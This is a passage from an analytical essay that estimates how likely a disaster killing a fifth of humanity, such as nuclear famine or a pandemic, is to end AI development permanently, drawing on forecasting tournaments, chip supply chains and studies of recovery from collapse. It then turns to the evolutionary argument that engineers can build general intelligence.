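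The National Academies wrote *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) after the US Congress asked for an independent assessment. The committee found the greatest uncertainty in two steps between war and famine: the fires and their emissions, and how people would respond to the damage. It also warned that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next. The National Academies recommended that US agencies support projects in which different teams compare their models, to help show why the models disagree. The assessment left out radioactive fallout, which could also kill people.

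At the report's launch, the committee said that researchers should concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes" (Exchange Monitor, *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*). An article on the report, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), includes thephrase "Scientists Are Divided" in its title. The United Nations General Assembly has voted to set up a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, whose final report is due in 2027 (Abbasi, 2025, *Ending Nuclear Weapons Before They End Us*). Until researchers narrow the soot estimates, it is best to assume that a large nuclear war might kill more than a fifth of humanity within a year and that a regional one probably would not.

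### What a pandemic would need

The share of humanity that a pandemic kills is the share it infects multiplied by the share of the infected who die. To kill a fifth of humanity, a disease would have to kill one in five patients if everyone caught it, or two in five if half did.

How many people catch a disease depends on its basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest model of an epidemic, people mix at random and never change their behaviour. If z is the share of people who eventually catch the disease, the chance that any one person escapes it is e^(−R₀z), so

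z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

This equation gives the fatality rate that a disease would need to kill 20% of humanity.

| R₀ | Share who catch it | Fatality rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | 94% | 21% |
| 5 | 99% | 20% |

Above an R₀ of about 3, extra transmissibility adds little to the death toll, because nearly everyone catches the disease anyway. The toll then depends on lethality, and most diseases that spread well are not lethal enough to kill a fifth of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed a few per cent of its patients, and COVID-19 killed fewer than 1%. H5N1 bird flu and MERS, a relative of COVID-19, are far more lethal but do not pass easily from person to person. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, and MERS about a third.

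Smallpox shows that a natural disease can have both properties. It killed about three in ten unvaccinated patients and had an R₀ of around 5, so in this simple model it would kill about 30% of a population with no immunity, which is above the one-fifth threshold. Health workers eradicated it by 1980, and the existing vaccine gives the world some defence if it returns.

The disease would also have to spread fast. Going from one case to eight billion takes 33 doublings, so a disease that starts with one person can infect nearly everyone within a year only if cases double at least every eleven days. COVID-19 cases doubled faster than that at first in many places. HIV, by contrast, kills almost everyone who goes untreated, but it has taken more than four decades to kill more than 40 million people.

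The model's weakest assumption is that people carry on as normal. If a quarter of patients were dying, people would stay at home whether or not their governments told them to. If this cut the number of people each patient infects from 2 to 1.2, the share who catch the disease would fall from 80% to 31%, and the disease would have to kill 64% of them, instead of 25%, to reach the threshold. A disease that spreads before its symptoms appear would be harder to avoid, and an engineered one might be too, since its makers could try to combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. Staying at home would also be dangerous, because people still need food, water and electricity, and somebody has to supply them.

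Pandemics the size of COVID-19 are much more likely than one that kills a fifth of humanity. Gavi's *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study* reports an estimate that a pandemic killing more than 25 million people has a 23% chance of happening within ten years and a 48% chance within 25. Both work out to about 2.6% a year. But 25 million deaths are only 0.3% of humanity, and a fifth would be about 66 times as many.

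### What forecasters have estimated

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely various disasters were to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, describes how 169 superforecasters and experts made individual forecasts, argued over them in teams and explained their reasoning in writing. The table gives the superforecasters' median answers. The institute asked about pandemics only in a follow-up survey, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

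| Cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Natural pandemic | not asked | not asked | 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | not asked | not asked | 0.8% |
| Non-human causes other than disease | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

The forecasts for the separate causes add up to about 8% by 2100, less than the 9.05% forecast for the total, because the forecasters answered each question separately and medians don't have to add up. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes barely affect the total. The superforecasters thought a natural pandemic was slightly more likely than an engineered one to kill a tenth of humanity, but that an engineered one was more than five times as likely as a natural one to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

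Specialists were more worried than the superforecasters. The AI experts put the chance of an AI disaster on this scale by 2100 at 12%, nearly six times as high. The nuclear experts, of whom there were only twelve, put the chance of a nuclear one at 8%, twice as high.

A larger survey of nuclear experts followed two years later in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on the surveys. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1%, and the median member of the American public 10%. Ten million people are about 0.1% of humanity, so these percentages don't estimate the chance of losing a fifth of it.

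The study is more useful for identifying what might raise the risk. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The experts thought open fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave it only a 5% chance. They divided the danger fairly evenly among five possible conflicts, including those between India and Pakistan and on the Korean Peninsula. The threat of famine depends greatly on which conflict occurs, because a war in Korea would probably burn far fewer cities than one between Russia and NATO.

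The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published the newest large assessment in October 2026. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reports that the commission found a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century from both nuclear famine and the malicious use of AI. But the commission took its odds from the 2022 tournament, so its agreement with the tournament is not independent confirmation. It also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

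### Taking out the disasters that strong AI would cause

The tournament's 9.05% includes disasters caused by AI, and most of these must be subtracted. If strong AI kills a fifth of humanity, it has already been built, so the disaster cannot explain why strong AI is never built. According to Anderson, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Even if he is right, machines capable of that would almost certainly count as strong AI, so his estimate is no reason to expect that strong AI will never be built.

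Subtracting the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI from their 9.05% for all causes leaves about 6.9% by 2100. Adding up their figures for the other causes gives about 5.9%. The subtraction removes slightly too much, because somebody could use an AI system well short of human level to design a pathogen or attack a nuclear command network, and such a disaster could come before strong AI. The Lancet Commission's concern about malicious use includes both biological and nuclear weapons.

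The subtraction also takes out too little, because it leaves in disasters that would happen after strong AI was built. A nuclear war in 2090 cannot prevent strong AI if engineers built it in 2050. If it were to arrive in 2050, only disasters before then would count, and the superforecasters' figures put the chance of those at about 3.1% (3.85% minus 0.73%).

### From a tenth of humanity to a fifth

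The tournament's threshold was 10% of humanity, so the next step is to estimate how many of those disasters would kill more than 20%. Many kinds of disaster follow something close to a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor each time the size doubles. If the chance of a disaster larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), then

P(over 20%) = P(over 10%) × 2^(−α)

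The exponent α measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, a disaster twice as large is half as likely. The table applies three values of α to the tournament's forecasts for 2100. These values are only illustrative, because there have been too few disasters of this size to measure α.

| Forecast for 2100 | Over 10% dead | Over 20%, α = 0.5 | Over 20%, α = 1 | Over 20%, α = 2 |
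|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, any cause | 9.05% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Superforecasters, without AI | 6.9% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 2.8% | 2% | 1% |
| Nuclear experts, nuclear weapons | 8% | 5.7% | 4% | 2% |

Published estimates allow a rough check of the table's values for pandemics. The chance of a pandemic that kills 25 million people is about 2.6% a year. Superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is about 0.023% a year. The second pandemic would kill about 33 times as many people and is about 110 times less likely, which fits an α of about 1.3. The two estimates come from different people who answered different questions, so this only suggests that the values are reasonable.

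A smooth curve may be the wrong shape for nuclear war. If the Rutgers team is right, a war between the United States and Russia would kill far more than 20% of humanity, so nearly every such war that passed the lower threshold would also pass the higher one. If the Los Alamos team is right, the same war might kill about 5%, mostly in the explosions, and pass neither threshold. The probability of nuclear war killing a fifth of humanity therefore depends much more on which team is right than on the value of α.

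The tournament also allowed five years for the deaths, while the threshold here allows one. A pandemic might come in several waves, and a famine could easily last into a third year. If half of the disasters that kill a fifth of humanity within five years cause most of those deaths in a single year, the 3.5% in the middle of the table falls to about 1.7%.

A 3.5% risk over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is equivalent to about 0.045% a year, and a 1.7% risk to about 0.022%, or one chance in 4,500. These figures use the compounding rule for yearly risks that Globaia's *How It Could Go* applies to the same tournament. They are well below most of the preset disaster risks in The Uncertain Future, mainly because those covered any disaster that would delay AI by decades, however few people it killed.

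### How far to trust these forecasts

The two surveys of nuclear risk are hard to reconcile, which is a reason to be cautious about both. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 a different panel of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills ten million, so the second forecast should have been at least as high as the first. The different time spans don't explain the gap, since the first forecast works out at about 0.06% a year and the second at about 0.05%. Perhaps the two panels held different views, or perhaps people find it hard to distinguish 1% from 2% when neither event has ever happened.

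Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, mostly about politics and economics. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that their skill extends to the end of the century or to events unlike any in the past. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the tournament rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. That may mean they were better forecasters in general, but superforecasters are a small community whose members often talk to each other, and their advantage came from predicting one another's answers.

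Experts have no long record of successful forecasts to weigh against this. In 2005, the specialists in Senator Lugar's survey gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. None happened, but that one outcome neither confirms nor refutes their forecast, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five.

Another method starts from past events. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) describe how Martin Hellman used the frequency of past nuclear crises to estimate the chance of another. The method also requires the chance that a crisis turns into a war, and history provides very little evidence about that. The Lancet Commission's 21 close calls came about once every three years, and none led to nuclear war. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, which implies a nuclear war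 about once in sixty years, the world had about a 34% chance of getting through all of them. If each had a 0.1% chance, which implies a war about once in three thousand years, the world had about a 98% chance. The absence of nuclear war so far would not be especially surprising in either case.

Rowe and Beard also cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. Over 75 years, the chance would range from less than 0.1% to more than 99%. They argue that officials may ignore the risk because the range is so wide, even though its high upper end is a reason to pay more attention.

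History does make the upper end look unlikely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and if the risk of nuclear war had been 7% a year since then, the chance of 77 years without one would have been about 0.4%. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would leave survivors to record it, so its absence from history is fairly good evidence against a high yearly risk. The argument would be less reliable for a disaster that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to observe it. The absence is much weaker evidence about low risks. The chance of 77 years without a disaster would have been 93% at a yearly risk of 0.1% and 99% at 0.01%, so we can't tell from those years which risk is closer to the truth.

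## Would such a disaster end AI development or only delay it?

A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would leave about 6.6 billion people, roughly the world's population in 2006. The world of 2006 had chip factories, search engines and university computer science departments, so the loss of people would not by itself prevent strong AI from being built. Whether development stopped, and for how long, would depend on who died and what else the disaster destroyed.

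### What AI development depends on

Companies train AI systems on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. According to the trade publication I-Connect007, chips make up more than 95% of the value of a leading AI server rack and more than half of the capital spending on an AI data centre. No country can make the most advanced chips alone. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) traces the raw materials to China and Ukraine, the design software to the United States, South Korea and Europe, the printing machines to the Netherlands and Japan, and the specialty chemicals to Japan. Losing any one of these supplies would stop a chip factory.

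ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, is one weak point among many. Tom's Hardware reported that the US Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group counted more than 50 points in the supply chain where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. Suppose a disaster has an independent 5% chance, a number invented for illustration, of knocking out each of 50 such points. The chance that all of them survive is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A worldwide disaster would therefore very probably interrupt chip-making, even if it left most suppliers unharmed.

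The most worrying concentration is in Taiwan, although estimates of its share depend on which chips analysts count. The Semiconductor Industry Association once estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres (smaller numbers denote newer generations) and South Korea the other 8%, and people still repeat those figures. It later put the 2022 shares at 69% and 31%, as Kelly Le reported in the *South China Morning Post*. TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, had a record 72.5% of the market for contract chip-making in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan, but that market includes older chips. Intel and Samsung can also make the newest generation, and both had 2-nanometre products on sale in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*.

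AI companies need Taiwan for more than its chip factories. Nvidia's next generation of AI computers, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

This dependence is falling only slowly. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, which would pay for ten factories. Even when all ten are finished, only about 30% of the company's capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below will be in the United States, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that advanced production would spread to the United States, Europe and Japan by 2032.

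Factories and data centres also need steady electricity. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a blockade could stop its factories without damaging them. Every power grid needs large transformers, which can take years to arrive even in good times. Investors also won't put billions into a factory unless they expect ports, courts and police to be working when it opens. After a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, governments would need the electricity, money and engineers for food, water and hospitals, so AI research could stop for years even if every data centre survived.

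### Where the deaths fall

Suppose that a pandemic kills a fifth of the people in every country but damages no buildings or machines. Chipmakers and their suppliers would lose a fifth of their engineers but keep their factories, designs and manuals. In a study of civilisational collapse, Luisa Rodriguez considered a disaster that kills half of humanity without damaging infrastructure. She expected at least some regions to keep their food, water, power and telecommunications systems running, and most of the experts she consulted thought it extremely unlikely that these systems would fail everywhere at once.

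One expert she consulted was less confident, and told her that some specialists expect the world economy to collapse if 40% of people have died or are not working. A pandemic that killed 20% could reach that level if another 20% were ill, caring for relatives or afraid to leave home. An economic collapse would stop AI development for a time, but billions of people would still know how to do their old jobs.

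A war over Taiwan, by contrast, might kill fewer than one person in ten thousand worldwide and still stop most production of AI chips within days. The factories cannot run without foreign machines and materials, as Pham and Scholten point out, so China would gain little by capturing them. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that a blockade could cost industries that use chips up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue, according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. In a 2022 study for American chipmakers, analysts estimated that US economic output could fall by 11% and China's by 16%, as the financial site Finviz reported.

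Those losses would amount to a severe depression, but the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe would still have their engineers, universities and most of their suppliers. A new chip factory takes several years to build in peacetime. TSMC started building its third Arizona factory in 2025 and expects its second, which is already standing, to reach volume production in late 2027. Replacing most of Taiwan's output would take longer, perhaps a decade, because builders in Arizona already face shortages of labour and water. Such a long delay would hardly change the probability that strong AI is never built.

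The death toll of a nuclear famine would also be a poor guide to its effect on AI, which would depend on where people starved. If most of them lived in countries with no part in the chip industry, more than a billion could die while the chip factories and their suppliers survived. But Japan and Taiwan import well over half their calories. If countries stopped trading food, as the Rutgers team assumed, a war on another continent could starve their chip workers.

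### Why a recovery is likely

The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, and the continent took roughly 150 to 200 years to regain its earlier population. But technology kept advancing in the meantime. Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, when Europe still had fewer people than in 1347. Some historians think the plague helped bring about the industrial revolution, because scarce and expensive labour gave employers more reason to invent machines. Rodriguez notes in a draft on recovery from collapse that the economic historian Gregory Clark disputes this, having found that the survivors' economic gains disappeared within a century.

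The rebuilding after 1945 was much faster. Bombing had wrecked many German and Japanese cities, yet by the mid-1950s West Germany and Japan were both producing more than before the war. They had lost buildings and machines but still had millions of trained workers, and the United States, whose factories the war had spared, supplied money, food and equipment. After a worldwide disaster, there might be no country able to give such help. But Rodriguez thinks it is very hard to come up with a disaster that damages every region equally, so some country could probably help the others, or at least carry on alone.

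Her draft deals with a far more extreme case, in which survivors lose industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. They would still have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, of which some 700,000 are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. After the first atomic test in 1945, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important 500,000 volumes and burying copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly because they thought enough books would survive in university towns that no one would bomb.

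Survivors could also study and reuse what was left of the old world. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a thousand years later people could smelt the steel of ruined skyscrapers much as their ancestors smelted ore.

Copies of AI models might survive as well. Several companies, including the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough working chips can run the model without training it again. After an interruption of a few years, published weights could save researchers much work, and the models could help train new engineers. The weights would be much less useful after a century, because disks decay and nobody can run a model without chips.

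To estimate how long recovery might take, Rodriguez started from the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the industrial revolution. She then guessed a multiplier for how much each difference between that period and a ruined modern world would speed up or slow down recovery. A multiplier of 2 means recovery goes twice as fast.

| Difference from the first time | Multiplier |
|---|---|
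| Leftover machines and materials, but less accessible fuel | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 |
| All together | about 3 to 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. If the industrial revolution was a lucky accident and would normally have taken 90,000 years to happen, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

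Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls that estimate very speculative. Without that contribution, the total speed-up factor falls to between 0.5 and 9, and the best guess becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. People who had lived as hunter-gatherers for several generations seem unlikely to still have property law or the scientific method. But even 18,000 years would be a setback rather than a permanent collapse, if humanity survived that long.

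Rodriguez estimated the chance that humanity would survive long enough to recover. The human genus has existed for so long that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000. At that risk, a recovery that takes 30,000 years on average would come before extinction with a probability of 870 ÷ (870 + 30), or about 97%. Her shorter recovery times raise the figure to as much as 99.99%. Based on the shorter history of *Homo sapiens* alone, the yearly risk could be as high as about one in 14,000, which would lower the chance of recovery to 32% if it again took 30,000 years on average. These figures exclude dangers that people create, such as the nuclear weapons and engineered viruses that a recovering civilisation would eventually have again.

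### What could prevent a recovery

Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. If burning fossil fuels warmed the planet enough to make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's levels.

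Fuel is the next difficulty. Britain industrialised on coal that lay close to the surface, and modern societies have since used up most of the easily reached oil. The philosopher William MacAskill, who advised Rodriguez on her research, is optimistic about recovery but singles out the exhaustion of fossil fuels as an exception. In 2022 he recommended Dartnell's *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) as one of the few detailed treatments of the problem, though he regretted its conclusion that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell writes that sunlight-concentrating mirrors cannot easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace, so people would have to burn something, though not necessarily a fossil fuel. Charcoal from managed forests would work,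 but it takes a great deal of land.

Plenty of coal remains. One open-pit mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's entire output in 1850, and survivors could dig there without advanced equipment. But Rodriguez doubts that there is enough for many recoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each industrial civilisation has a 30% chance of collapsing before it builds strong AI, and that the first collapse has a 3% chance of being permanent, the second 10% and the third 30%, because each leaves less fuel. The first collapse then adds 0.9 percentage points to the probability that strong AI is never built, the second another 0.9 and the third 0.7, so a forecaster who considered only the first would miss nearly two-thirds of the combined risk.

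Books cannot preserve everything. The Romans built the Pantheon and the Colosseum with concrete, but later generations mostly could not make it again until 1824, even though both buildings were still standing. Dartnell complains that today's libraries are badly organised for rebuilding, because their books explain current methods and leave out the intermediate steps. Chip-making would be very hard to relearn from books, since its engineers learn much of their craft from one another on the job.

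How much of that craft survived would depend on how many people shared it. Suppose a factory needs 100 skills that nobody can learn from a book, and two employees have each skill. If every employee has a 20% chance of dying, the chance that both holders of a given skill die is 4%, and the chance that the factory keeps all 100 skills is less than 2%. If five employees have each skill, the chance of keeping all 100 is about 97%. The skills most likely to be lost are therefore those that only a few people at a single firm have.

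Engineers have already developed chipmaking from scratch once. They made the first integrated circuits in the late 1950s, and about sixty years later their successors were printing chips with ASML's most advanced machines. An industrial society that remembered only that chips were possible might need about as long, or longer if it were much poorer. Lost skills alone would probably delay AI development by decades, and the delay could be much longer if industry collapsed too.

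Political obstacles might delay recovery for longer than technical ones. In Song China, output of iron and food grew so fast that some historians see the beginnings of an industrial revolution, which stalled when the dynasty fell in the 13th century. Survivors who blamed technology for the disaster might also refuse to rebuild it. Rodriguez finds it implausible that this refusal would be permanent, because every surviving group would have to keep refusing forever, while any group that rebuilt would become richer and stronger. Forcing everyone to comply would require modern weapons and surveillance. Her argument is weaker for strong AI than for technology in general, because a society could rebuild its power stations, hospitals and computers and still ban strong AI out of fear.

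### How demanding permanence is

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines "unrecoverable collapse" precisely so that forecasters can estimate its probability. Either world economic output must stay below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population must stay below one million. The condition must begin before 2100 and last without a break for at least a million years.

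A trillion dollars is about 1% of world output in 2022, and a million years is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. A dark age of 50,000 years would be too short to count. A million bad years interrupted by one good century would not count either, because the condition must hold continuously.

People who remained forever at the technological level of 1900 would never build strong AI, but the institute would not call their situation an unrecoverable collapse, because they would probably produce more than $1 trillion a year. The chance that a disaster ends AI development permanently is therefore somewhat higher than the chance of unrecoverable collapse. It may not be much higher, because the world once went from the technology of 1900 to computers within fifty years.

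Human extinction would end AI development permanently, but it is very unlikely to follow the loss of a fifth of humanity. Rodriguez thinks extinction within a generation becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people have died, which would leave between 8,000 and 80,000 alive.

### When war speeds up research

Some wars have sped up the development of computers. British codebreakers began using Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking German ciphers, in early 1944. The US Army paid for ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer finished in Philadelphia in late 1945, because it needed artillery firing tables. Neither government would probably have spent so much on untried machines in peacetime. The Cold War had a similar effect without direct fighting between the superpowers. In the early 1960s the American missile and space programmes bought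 most of the first integrated circuits, which helped manufacturers lower the price.

The Second World War also destroyed computers. Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer, the Z3, in Berlin in 1941, and an air raid wrecked it two years later. Britain dismantled most of its Colossus computers after the war and kept them secret for about thirty years, so few later designers could learn from them. Research advanced fastest in the United States, where no bombs fell on the factories and laboratories.

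A war today might speed up AI in the same way if it left the chip supply chain intact and convinced governments that AI would decide the outcome. These conditions are much easier to imagine in a long rivalry or a limited war than in a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity. Such a disaster would kill people more than thirty times as fast as the Second World War did. A pandemic might encourage automation by making workers scarce, as the Black Death perhaps did, but only once the survivors had enough food and electricity.

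### From a disaster to "never"

The chance that such a disaster prevents strong AI from ever being built is the chance that one happens before strong AI exists, multiplied by the chance that it then ends development permanently. The table uses assumed values for both. The disaster chances, in the top row, cover roughly the range that the 2022 tournament's forecasts suggest for this century.

| Chance that the disaster is permanent | 1% chance of disaster | 2% chance of disaster | 5% chance of disaster |
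|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

Moving from the left column to the right multiplies the result by five, and moving from the top row to the bottom multiplies it by 5,000. Forecasters disagree within limits about the chance of disaster, and they have crises, pandemics and climate models to work from. They have no precedent for estimating whether a disaster would end AI development permanently, because every collapse so far has been local and people elsewhere carried on.

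Rodriguez's figures can narrow the range a little. If one disaster in ten of this size destroyed industry and farming everywhere, which is a guess and probably a high one, and humanity then had a 3% chance of never recovering, a disaster of this size would have a 0.3% chance of ending AI development permanently. With a 2% chance of such a disaster, the chance that strong AI is never built for this reason is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. In her bleakest case, recovery takes about 300,000 years, as long as it took the first time, and the higher extinction risk means that humanity has about a 95% chance of never recovering. The chance that strong AI is never built for this reason is then about 0.19%, or roughly one in 500.

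These figures apply to disasters in this century. If engineers still had not built strong AI by 2100, the risk would continue, and a setback lasting centuries would leave more time for a second disaster. But disaster's contribution to the probability that strong AI is never built would have to grow enormously to match the contribution from software that proves too hard. A 5% chance of disaster would add as much as a 5% chance that nobody can write the program only if every such disaster ended AI development permanently.

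## Does human evolution show that engineers can build general intelligence?

If disasters add so little to the chance that strong AI is never built, that chance depends much more on how hard the software is to write. The best-known reason for optimism about the software is the evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, by preserving whichever random changes helped animals survive and breed. The argument is that engineers, who can plan, can probably produce it too.

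### Moravec's and Chalmers's versions

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that when we find something that evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared intelligence to flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air could fly, and engineers far surpassed these animals within a few decades of the first aeroplanes. Early flying machines lacked engines powerful enough for their weight, and Moravec thought that AI similarly lacked fast enough computers. He estimated that the computers of his day were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and that the electronics industry could close the gap in ten years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he added that engineers could build intelligence in small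 steps, as evolution had, and so would not need a great theory of it.

Moravec also made the reverse claim, that we shouldn't expect to find anything in nature that our technology can't build. This was false of the technology of 1976, which couldn't build a brain or even a blade of grass. If he meant the technology people will eventually have, he was assuming what he wanted to show.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a shorter version in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that because evolution produced human-level intelligence, we can too, within centuries. His conclusion holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention, so he was arguing that the task is feasible, not that anyone is certain to complete it.

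Chalmers noted that one could resist the argument by saying that evolution might have needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To make these objections explicit, he reworded the first premise to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which someone who believed in extraordinary luck would have to deny. He thought the premise was still plausible. But luck is harder to dismiss than he suggested, because no one would exist to discuss the question if the luck had been bad.

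### The argument from problem difficulty

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated the argument into steps. In what they call the argument from problem difficulty, evolution serves only as a measure of how hard the problem is, and engineers are free to solve it by any method. (They treat the idea of rerunning evolution on fast computers as a separate argument.) The steps are roughly these:

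1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If producing it is not hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do so before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

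Biologists have established step 1 beyond reasonable doubt. Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant step 4. It is even safer to assume if the question is only whether strong AI will ever be built, because a delay of a century would not matter. A disaster or a lasting ban could still make step 4 false.

Whether the argument is sound therefore depends almost entirely on steps 2 and 3. In step 2, "not hard" means that evolution can produce human-level intelligence without extraordinary luck, so that it would appear on a good share of the planets that have life. Step 3 infers what engineers can do from what evolution can do. Because the argument needs both steps, a forecaster who gives step 2 a probability of 70%, and step 3 a probability of 80% if step 2 is true, can be only 56% confident that the argument is sound.

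The other 44% is not the chance that engineers will fail, because they might succeed even at something evolution achieved by a fluke. They don't search the way evolution does. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough in programmers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### From evolution to engineers

Evolution explores small random changes in large populations over many generations. People have less time and fewer resources, but they have theories and foresight. In his slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern humans. He treats evolution's success at a task as an upper limit on how hard that task is. If intelligent search is much faster than blind search, the difficulty for engineers should be well below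 that limit, although he notes that the speed-up may vary between problems.

But the limit applies to engineers only if they are at least as good as evolution at the problem. Fossils and genes can show what evolution achieved and how long it took, but not how good programmers are at finding algorithms. Shulman and Bostrom say that optimism about AI researchers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Without it, step 3 comes close to assuming the conclusion.

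The history of flight provides some evidence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes an imagined debate in which one side forecasts when people will fly from when engines can match bird muscle for power and weight. A sceptic objects that birds took billions of generations to evolve, so matching their muscle gives engineers no reason to expect quick success. The historical data on engines favours the forecaster.

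But flight is only one case, and Moravec could choose it because he knew engineers had achieved it. A fairer test would list things that evolved and count how many engineers have matched. They have matched sonar, for example, but have not yet built a machine that feeds, repairs and copies itself, as flies do.

AI research itself had a mixed record in the mid-1970s. Moravec observed that programs could already do algebra and play good chess, but did worst at seeing, hearing and common sense, abilities that people find natural and that evolved over a very long time. He blamed slow computers. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a note of May 1976 filed under the initials of John McCarthy, disputes this. It says there was no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power.

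The note was right about the ideas. By the late 1990s the fastest supercomputers were more than a million times as fast as the computer Moravec had used as his standard, but no program running on them could see or hold a conversation as well as a person. Still, according to the note, even the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough.

The same history made Chalmers cautious, because every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and the pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions that failed. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close. Even so, he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. AI research since 2010 provides better evidence for or against step 3 than anything biologists could find.

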